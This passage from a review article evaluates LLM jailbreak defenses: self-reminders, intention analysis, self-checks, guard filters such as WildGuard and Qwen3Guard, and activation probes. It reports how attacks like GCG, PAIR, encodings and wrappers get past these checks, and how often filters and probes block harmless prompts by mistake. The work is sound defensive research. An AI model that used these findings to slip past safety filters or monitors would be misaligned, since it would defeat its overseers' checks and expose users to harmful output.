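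False alarms look much more common in the later study. The direct version blocked 22.1% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, the highest rate of any configuration. The intent version blocked about 9%, judging by the study's normalised scores. AlpacaEval had not revealed this problem because few of its questions are close to a forbidden topic. Asking a model to quote the offending part of a prompt may also make it more likely to find one in a harmless prompt.

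### Reminders and intention analysis

A self-reminder adds instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content, usually two sentences before the user's request and one after it. It needs no second model. Xie and colleagues introduced the method for ChatGPT in 2023.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) reported an early re-run on GPT-3.5, in which the reminder's effect depended on the attack. The reminder lowered the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but that of PAIR's prose rewrites only from 72.8% to 67.2%. The paper's explanation is that hand-written jailbreaks have distinctive wording that a reminded model easily recognises. The paper also introduces its own attack, so its authors had a motive to show the defense failing against that attack, but less of a motive to show it failing against PAIR, a rival.

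More recent results are mixed. In Security Cube, a self-reminder on Llama-3-8B did almost as well as the best probe. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026), it did very little for three diffusion language models, which fill in masked words throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. With the reminder in place, an attack designed for such models still succeeded on 69.5% to 72.0% of HarmBench requests, modestly less often than without it. On JailbreakBench requests, the attack succeeded more often with the reminder on all three models.

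A reminder adds no detector, so it can only draw on the safety training the target model already has. This may be why it helps Llama-3-8B, which refuses most attacks even without it. The reminder also competes with the attacker's text to influence the model's response. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reactivating Alignment* that attacks can instruct a model to ignore safety prompts or adopt a malicious role, and that such instructions also threaten optimised safety suffixes such as RPO.

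Re-runs of self-reminders don't always test the same thing, either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the template to diffusion models without changing its wording, so the prompt tells them to be "a responsible ChatGPT". In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the baseline called Self-Reminder is a different procedure, in which the model writes feedback on its own answer after each exchange and the system adds this feedback to later prompts. A poor score for this baseline would be weak evidence about the original reminder.

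In intention analysis, the target model first states the essential intention behind the user's request. It then receives this analysis, the original prompt and an instruction to give a final response. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) reports consistent and significant safety gains across a range of models, with general helpfulness preserved. It attributes the gains to a weaker tendency to follow jailbreak instructions.

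The analysis step is vulnerable to attack because the model has to read the attacker's whole prompt before it can say what the attacker wants. Instructions to ignore safety prompts, like those Chen and colleagues describe, could also distort the model's account of the attacker's intention.

### Can a model catch what has already fooled it?

The first SelfDefend experiments test the objection fairly directly, because they had the same model both answer and check the same prompts. This table shows how often each model answered an attack and how often it missed the attack when asked to check the prompt, averaged over the ten kinds of attack.

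| Model | Answered the attack | Missed it, direct check | Missed it, intent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 88.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 7.1% | 14.7% |

GPT-4 was much better at recognising attacks than at resisting them. GPT-3.5 was worse at recognising attacks when asked to quote the harmful part, and better when asked to summarise the intent first. A model can therefore recognise a prompt as harmful even if it gives in to it, but this depends on the model and how it is asked. Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest that asking for the harmful part relies more on a model's own ability to tell harmful from harmless, and that asking for the intent helps weaker models to reason.

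However, GPT-4's mistakes in the two roles are not independent. With the direct check, it missed 21 of the 200 prompts produced by PAIR and TAP, and it had also answered 18 of those 21. It answered only 32% of the 200 overall, so about seven would have got past both if the two kinds of mistake were unrelated. This partly supports the objection, but some of the overlapping cases may not be mistakes. PAIR and TAP rewrite requests repeatedly, and a rewritten request may no longer be harmful. GPT-4 would then be right to pass it and answer it, but a count based on refusal phrases would still include it as a successful attack.

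None of this tests the reply that finished answers are easier to judge, because SelfDefend never reads the answer. Self Defense does, and its 98% detection rate is consistent with the reply, though the sample was small and easy. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) adds broader support, finding that language models can identify both attacked prompts and the resulting answers with high accuracy, including when nonsense suffixes defeat Llama Guard and commercial filters. It acknowledges that attacks on the self-check exist, but rates the method as the strongest defense available at the time. Chen and colleagues base their defense on a similar idea, comparing the prompt with the answer as the model writes it. They reason that the answer tends to show what the user wanted, however well the prompt hides it.

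The self-check becomes much weaker when the attacker targets the checker. Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked Self Defense's checker on its own, trying to make it reply that a text was not harmful. GCG succeeded 99% of the time and RLbreaker, which uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts, 82%. The same two attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time against SelfDefend's fine-tuned checkers.

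These figures come from a rival team and probably overstate the danger to a complete system. Self Defense checks only the target model's answer, so an attacker would first have to get the target model to repeat the deceptive text in that answer. This may not be hard, because a jailbroken model is already following the attacker's instructions and may copy out a string when told to. SelfDefend's checker reads the attacker's prompt directly, so an attacker can skip this step.

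## Do safety filters recognise harmful prompts they have not seen before?

A separately trained filter avoids one weakness of self-checks, because the model judging the prompt is not the one the prompt has just fooled. But the filter's performance depends heavily on its training examples. If these include prompts from a public test, or close variants of them, a high score on that test is weak evidence of how well the filter will handle new prompts.

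### How a filter learns what to block

Developers make most filters by fine-tuning a general language model on prompts and answers labelled harmful or harmless, which teaches it to produce these labels itself. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard all work this way and differ mainly in where their training examples come from.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) published their training set of 86,759 items. Language models wrote most of the prompts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The team then used the WildTeaming tool to disguise many of them with tricks collected from real chatbot conversations. They also added 1,888 prompts from real users and 9,491 from older safety datasets.

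Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard filter on about 1.19 million examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers collected seed prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more like them. Several Qwen models then chose most of the labels by vote. To keep the filter from relying on superficial cues, the developers paired harmful requests with harmless ones that have the same sentence structure.

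Meta had not released Llama Guard's training data when Rao and colleagues wrote, so outsiders couldn't check it for overlap with public tests.

### How test prompts get into the training data

Overlap between training and test data is sometimes documented. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the training data for a small public detector, which includes a well-known jailbreak collection and prompts from XSTest, a public test of excessive refusal. Testing the detector on either source would partly measure memorisation. Overlap can also be hidden when a language model writes synthetic training examples, because the model may reproduce test prompts from its own training data, and a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases.

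Test prompts can also resemble a filter's training data too closely even when none have leaked into it. In its headline result, WildGuard cut the attack success rate on Tulu-2, an open chat model, from 79.8% to 2.4%. The attacks came from WildJailbreak. WildTeaming generated their disguises, as well as thousands of the prompts WildGuard had trained on. In the 2025 comparison of nine other attacks, WildGuard let through 35.2%.

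Rao and colleagues also measured how much each source of training data contributes. They used F1, a score that penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Here "caught" and "missed" are numbers of harmful prompts, and a perfect filter scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. Removing the 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the training data, lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test of real users' prompts. A small amount of training data similar in style to the test prompts can therefore raise the score a lot.

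Developers also keep using the same tests. *GLiGuard* (2026) tests how well a new filter classifies prompts on five public datasets, all of which were already in Qwen3Guard's evaluation. If teams choose their training recipes by these scores, filters will gradually fit the tests even if nobody trains on a test prompt.

### 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten open filters on public prompts and on novel prompts written for the study. Of the 1,300 public prompts, about 800 are harmful and 500 are harmless messages from OpenAssistant conversations. The harmful ones are mostly jailbreaks from two online collections, plus 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Of the 145 novel prompts, 135 count as harmful. More than half of the novel set presents a request as research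 or corporate business. Others use social engineering or are borderline cases under a policy.

Each filter processed each prompt once. The table covers the nine filters for which the paper lists both accuracies. The last two columns are estimates based on the paper's figures, assuming each filter was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Drop (points) | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, novel |
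|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
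| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The drops in accuracy are misleading for some filters, because 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the novel ones are. A filter that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the novel set, a drop of more than 31 points unrelated to novelty. The different shares of harmless prompts explain nearly all of the drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set.

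For the filters with the best public scores, the difference in the mix of prompts explains little or none of the drop in detection between public and novel prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful novel ones. The detection rates of WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B each fell by about half.

Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best because it lost only 6.5 points, but its score was already low. It caught half of the harmful public prompts and handled only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. In 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, as Nemotron-Safety-8B did in 13.6% of cases. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better choice than 3.2 despite its much larger drop, because it caught nearly as many novel attacks and handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly.

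The novel set has 145 prompts, so results on it have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to be due to chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop of 6.5 points could be. Most of the novel categories contain ten prompts, so one prompt changes a filter's result in such a category by ten points.

The set of novel prompts also can't show how often filters miss new attacks in general. Young acknowledges that the prompts may favour styles expected to succeed. It is also debatable whether some of them are attacks. For example, one is a general question about protection against social engineering, and a filter that lets it through isn't clearly wrong. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another, but they may still have used a different standard of harm from the filters' developers.

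The scoring may have lowered Qwen3Guard's results in particular. This filter labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and its developers intend "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Requests in professional language are likely to get that label. Young's description of the script that read the filters' outputs mentions safe and unsafe labels but not controversial ones. If the script counted "controversial" as a pass or an error, part of the 57-point drop comes from the scoring. Publishing the raw verdicts would show whether it does.

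### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger contrast for the Protect AI detector, which they compared with their own. It scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 behaviours, half of them harmful, where it caught none of the harmful requests. The team describes this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts overlap with public data.

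There is little evidence for the overlap. Neves and colleagues say the language model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns when it wrote the 50 prompts, but they don't show that any of these prompts were in the detector's training data. A competent detector might also get a perfect score on 50 prompts without any overlap, since that score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

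The two sets also test different skills. The 50 prompts include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to take control of its behaviour. Protect AI built the detector to find injections and warns in its model card that it doesn't detect jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's behaviours are plainly worded harmful requests, such as a request for malware, and contain no planted instructions for the detector to find.

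A larger test supports this explanation. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran the same detector on a collection of public datasets:

| Type of prompt | Flagged by the Protect AI detector |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% |
| Indirect injections (hidden in emails, code or tool outputs) | 8.0% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 4.2% |

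The detector again missed every plain harmful request but caught most jailbreaks, despite the warning on its model card. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 instead caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. The jailbreak figure is close to the 22% estimated above for LlamaGuard-3-8B on Young's public prompts, most of which are jailbreaks.

The F1 of zero also conflicts with how Neves and colleagues calculated F1. They report the best score each detector reached as they varied its threshold. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on their 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so a search over all thresholds can't end at zero. The AUROC of 0.600 is more informative because it shows that the detector was only slightly better than chance at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. The team's own system reached an F1 of 0.714, not far above the score for flagging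 everything, and blocked 53% of the harmless prompts.

Task mismatch is therefore the better explanation for the zero, though some memorisation is still possible. The 8.0% on indirect injections is harder to explain this way, since the detector was built to find injections. The formats may have been unfamiliar, or many of the attacks may never have reached the detector. The sample code on its model card reads only the first 512 tokens, and more than half of Fomin's indirect injections come from a dataset that put the planted instruction at the end of a document. If Fomin kept the 512-token limit, it would have cut off the attack in the longer documents.

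### Contamination, unfamiliar style or the wrong task?

A filter can do worse on new prompts for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The first is contamination, where the training data contained the test prompts or near-copies and so inflated the filter's public score. This calls for a fresh test. The second is an unfamiliar style, where the filter learned to recognise certain wording that the new prompts lack. More varied training data might help. The third is a task mismatch, where the developers never trained the filter to catch this kind of prompt, so its users need a different filter or a second one.

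Fomin's other experiments show that drops can occur without contamination. They use probes, but the design would work for text filters too. Fomin found no malicious prompts that appeared in more than one dataset, but the probes still did much worse on datasets left out of training than on new samples from the datasets used in training. Fomin then left out whole categories. A probe caught 71.1% of plain harmful requests when the two datasets of such requests were left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. The further drop suggests that much of the probe's ability to detect these requests came from training on the other dataset.

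Young's novel set can't separate the three causes, because the novel prompts differ from the public ones in several ways. Young raises contamination as a possibility but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Unfamiliar style seems more likely to be the main cause. The best of the ten filters caught only 25% of the prompts written in corporate language, and several of the filters had done so poorly on the public prompts that they can hardly have memorised many of those.

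A better experiment would start with a filter whose training data are public, such as WildGuard. Researchers would train one copy on all the data and a second copy after removing anything close to a public test prompt. If the second copy did worse on the public test but equally well on new prompts, contamination had inflated the original score. They would then give the second copy three new test sets:

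- new harmful requests in the style of the public test
- the same requests in an unfamiliar style, such as business correspondence
- a kind of attack that the training data don't cover

A drop between the first two sets would measure the effect of style, and a further drop on the last would suggest a task mismatch. Each set would need the same share of harmless prompts and the same labelling rules. With about 600 harmful prompts per set, the margin of error would be around 4 points, half that in Young's study. For a filter with private training data, such as Qwen3Guard, researchers could still roughly estimate contamination by comparing its scores on the public test and the first new set.

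All these prompts are static, so an adaptive attacker would probably get more past a filter.

### Does reasoning help a filter generalise?

A filter that reasons in writing might identify the underlying request in an unfamiliar prompt. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, let through fewer attacks than WildGuard in the 2025 comparison, but the two filters also differ in other ways, so the reasoning may not explain the result.

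*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, both fine-tuned on WildGuard's training data. One version learned to give a verdict directly, while the other learned to reason first, using explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| Version | F1, public safety tests | F1, custom policies | Added delay |
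|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | – |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 | 170.7% |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 | 34.9% |

Reasoning raised F1 by only about 0.01 on the public tests. The gain was larger on custom policies, where the rules given to the filter differ from those it learned in training. But these policies test whether a filter can apply a new definition of harm, rather than whether it can recognise a familiar harm in new words.

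Much of the small gain on public tests seems to come from training on explanations, and the filter may not need to write explanations when it runs. The team trained another version whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and it scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without.

Most of a reasoning filter's score on the public tests can't come from memorising test prompts that leaked into WildGuard's training data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.774 before any filter training, and a reasoning filter trained on just 500 examples scored 0.828. Llama-3.1-8B's original training data may still have included some of the test prompts.

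The delay is small in absolute terms. The version without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per item on a server with eight powerful graphics processors, so full reasoning would take about 0.05 seconds and a single sentence of reasoning about 0.026. These are averages over large batches, and a single user on slower hardware would wait longer. Reasoning can also fail. When Fomin told an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step before judging a prompt, it ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the attack prompts, so none of its outputs were usable.

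The false positive rate is unclear, because very different filters can have the same F1. Suppose half of the prompts in a test are harmful. A filter that catches 80% of them and blocks 10% of the harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.84, and so does one that catches 90% and blocks 24%. A company with mostly harmless users would strongly prefer the first. To find out whether reasoning helps with unfamiliar wording and how many more harmless requests it blocks, researchers could test Sreedhar and colleagues' filters with and without reasoning on prompts like Young's and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

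## Do probes detect harm, or the wording of familiar test prompts?

A probe classifies a prompt using the target model's internal activations, while a text filter uses only the text. If those activations represent harmfulness, a probe could detect a harmful request even when the wording is new. But probes are trained on labelled examples, and the harmful and harmless examples often come from different datasets, so a probe may learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting harm.

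### How a probe is built

To build a simple probe, researchers run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the target model. They save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, that gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. The model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

Training a linear probe adjusts the weight given to each of these numbers until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. This places a flat boundary, which is the default threshold, in a 4,096-dimensional space. A prompt's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is.

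A perfect score on the training prompts is little evidence that a probe detects harm, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate almost any d + 1 points, whatever their labels. Researchers could label 800 prompts by tossing a coin and still fit a perfect probe to Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations. They therefore test probes on prompts kept out of training. If these come from the same datasets, a good score shows that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in some way the probe can detect, but the difference could be topic, length or phrasing.

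### A 99% score on prompts from a familiar source

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes a probe that reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a six-layer neural network and runs in less than a millisecond. On three public safety datasets, the paper reports F1 scores of 99.1% (WildJailbreak), 82.7% (BeaverTails) and 83.5% (AEGIS 2.0).

Khatri and colleagues wanted to classify a prompt's intent, so they used only WildJailbreak's plainly worded prompts. The 99.1% therefore does not measure jailbreak detection, despite the dataset's name. They also trained the probe on some of these prompts and tested it on others. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe beat Llama Guard 3, which scored 77.3%, but it had again trained on the dataset's training prompts, an advantage that a general filter lacks.

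The paper concludes that safety information in the model's activations is "organized in linearly separable form". The experiment can't show this, because its classifier is a six-layer network, which can separate classes that aren't linearly separable.

### What happens on unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate for every combination of model and datasets.

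The team then trained two probes per model, each on a different set of harmful questions. Both used ordinary instructions from Alpaca as harmless examples. The table shows how these fourteen probes performed on datasets they weren't trained on.

| Test set | Type of prompt | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |

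Every HarmBench prompt in this test counts as harmful, so accuracy is the share of prompts caught at one fixed threshold. Low accuracy could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. It could also mean that the probe still ranks them well but gives all unfamiliar prompts lower scores, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the detection rate.

The Dolly results suggest that the probes also became worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones, which is worse than blocking at random. If harmful prompts still generally scored higher, any threshold would flag a larger share of them. AUROC figures for the same tests would show how well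 the probes still ranked the prompts.

Changing the probe's design made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, did about as badly as those on the chat versions.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one harmful dataset, so a broader collection might have worked better. Fomin tested this with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, using leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Ordinary cross-validation splits each dataset between training and testing, so the probe is always tested on prompts from the same sources it was trained on.

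| Target model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points.)

Part of the gap may come from how the scores were combined. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then trained 17 separate probes and pooled their scores to calculate the leave-one-dataset-out AUROC. If some probes give generally higher scores than others, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks prompts well.

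A probe could often classify a prompt from its source alone, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A separate classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. The problem also affects mixed datasets. On one that is half injections and jailbreaks and half harmless text, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training.

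Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the directions in the activations that best identify the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, so the probe probably uses some of the same directions to detect attacks. This doesn't prove that recognising datasets causes the gap, and when Fomin removed 14 features that had looked like dataset shortcuts, AUROC barely changed.

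*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a later study from the same company, Zenity, found a similar drop, although it is not independent of the first. It used 29 datasets and five probe designs, and AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), also from Zenity, tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench left out of training. The probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on HarmBench, but caught only 24.2% of it at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. Broad training seems to have preserved much of the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a company that can tolerate few false alarms would still miss most of these requests.

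Ordinary typing errors can have a similar effect. David and colleagues added about three to each prompt, mostly near the end, where their probe takes its reading. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Probes trained on short inputs also fail to generalise to long ones, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

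### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts, replacing the dangerous words but keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove the original phrasing. The table gives the results for HarmBench, which was part of the training data this time.

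| Target model | Accuracy on original test | Cleaned prompts wrongly flagged | Paraphrased prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

(One passage of the paper implies that low accuracy on cleaned prompts would be a good sign, but its discussion of the paraphrased prompts makes clear that the probes were wrongly flagging harmless text.)

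The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Together, these results are good evidence that the probes relied on sentence patterns and alarming words. The harmless examples in their training data were general instructions, so training never required the probes to distinguish a request for a bomb from a similarly worded request for bread.

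The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier tests, such probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones, so they would probably classify harmless paraphrases correctly whatever they had learned. A fairer test would also include paraphrases of the original harmful prompts.

The paper's comparison of the probes with a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases is also inconclusive. The classifier scored between 84% and 100% on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%, so vocabulary alone is enough to tell these datasets apart. The probes could still have used other information to reach their near-perfect scores.

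Tsatsos (2026) made a more informative comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a study of whether a probe still works on a model's successors. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they must have used something beyond the surface text.

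The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on OR-Bench, which they had not been trained on. Their AUROCs there were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to detect sensitive topics better than harm.

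Tsatsos also reports that a threshold catching 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. This gap probably overstates the effect of changing datasets. The default threshold caught 59% to 81% of the same OR-Bench prompts, so the new threshold must have required more extreme scores. A probe is unlikely to catch 90% of prompts it hasn't trained on at such a threshold, so Tsatsos probably set it using the probe's own training prompts, which get unusually extreme scores.

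A test can also let a detector score well without recognising harm. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, rewrote prompts in simple encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but only because it could recognise encoded text. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

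### Better examples and a better place to read

If the training data cause the shortcut, better-matched examples should reduce it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests this on prompt-injection probes across six models. A standard probe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of harmless conversations matched to the attacked ones. Training on such harmless conversations cut this to 17% for applications included in the training data, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. The same classifier trained on the standard data still flagged most of the matched harmless conversations, so the improvement came from the examples.

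Probing the models at a different point might also help. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and almost all of the harmless instructions. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in these easy cases, even though the probes had failed to extract that distinction.

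David and Fomin combined the two methods. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and ran the probe at the end of it. The system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the results for HarmBench, which was again left out of training.

| Target model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Caught at 1% false positives, no instruction | Caught at 1% false positives, with instruction |
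|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.911 | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.891 | 0.927 | 31.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.851 | 0.921 | 16.8% | 62.0% |

HarmBench is a favourable example. Averaged over nine datasets, the instruction raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC on Llama by nearly as much, which would be surprising if the instruction worked by making the model assess harm. But at the strict threshold, those labels cut detection of HarmBench on Llama to 4.5%, so naming the real categories seems to matter in practice.

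### Harmful intent is not the same as a successful attack

Even a probe that recognised every harmful request might not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) much at a realistic threshold. Harmful intent is a property of the request alone, whereas an attack's success also depends on the target model, the randomness in sampling its response, and the judge. Blocking an attack that the target model would have refused anyway does not change the ASR.

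Luo and colleagues measured both with the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each request twice, once in plain wording and once inside a jailbreak wrapper (text that disguises or reframes it). They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

Unlike an ordinary probe, their detector inserts three artificial tokens near the start of the prompt and measures the model's attention to them from the end of the prompt. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these measurements into a score. The team trained it to recognise harmful intent, and it did this well, with an AUROC of 0.936 on plain requests and 0.803 on wrapped ones. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%.

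The detector did much worse at picking out the attacks that succeeded. Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for success was 0.220, meaning that a random successful attack scored higher than a random failed one only 22% of the time. The next table shows how this affects a filter whose threshold is set on harmless prompts.

| Intended false positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Harmful answers remaining |
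|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 27 |
| 5% (actual 5.7%) | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 23 |
| 10% (actual 11.1%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 19 |

At the first threshold, the filter still stopped four attacks that would have succeeded, whereas randomly blocking 5.7% of all prompts would have stopped only one or two. But it blocked 35 attacks in total, and the other 31 would have failed anyway. Reporting only how many attacks the filter blocked would make it look more than twice as effective as it was.

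A likely reason for the reversal is that obvious harm both raises a request's detector score and makes Llama more likely to refuse it. Milder requests may also contribute, since they would score lower and be answered more often. However, the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for each request's score without its wrapper, so mildness probably isn't the whole explanation.

With only 27 successes, the figures are uncertain, and blocking 4 of 27 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 34%. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 of the 27 as successes, although the AUROC for success stayed at 0.220. On two other target models, with detectors fitted to each, the AUROC was 0.078 for Qwen, based on ten successes, and 0.470 for Mistral, which is close to guessing. Mistral had answered 68% of the plain requests, so the wrappers made little difference.

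Results also varied across seven stronger attacks on Llama. With Llama Guard as the judge, the AUROC for success ranged from 0.19 for GCG to 0.48 for PAIR and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Overall, the score never reliably identified successful attacks and often ranked them too low.

Luo and colleagues tried four other internal signals on the wrapped requests and got AUROCs of 0.145 to 0.248. Those signals measure attention or how likely the model is to refuse, so the test still needs repeating with ordinary linear probes. A low AUROC for success is unsurprising for a signal that measures refusal.

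### Training a detector on outcomes

A natural alternative is to train on outcomes, labelling each attack by whether it worked. Luo and colleagues did this with the same attention measurements, and the AUROC for predicting which wrapped requests would succeed rose from 0.220 to 0.930. It was 0.875 on a family of wrappers left out of training. When the outcome-trained detector blocked the same number of harmful requests as the original, about four harmful answers remained instead of 23. This comparison didn't hold the number of blocked harmless users constant, so it doesn't show that a company could get the same benefit without blocking more of them.

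On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, which use more varied disguises, the detector's AUROC was 0.725. The researchers seem to have retrained the detector on part of this set, so even that figure doesn't show how well it works on an unfamiliar dataset. A simple text classifier trained the same way scored 0.651, so using the model's internal signals gave only a modest advantage.

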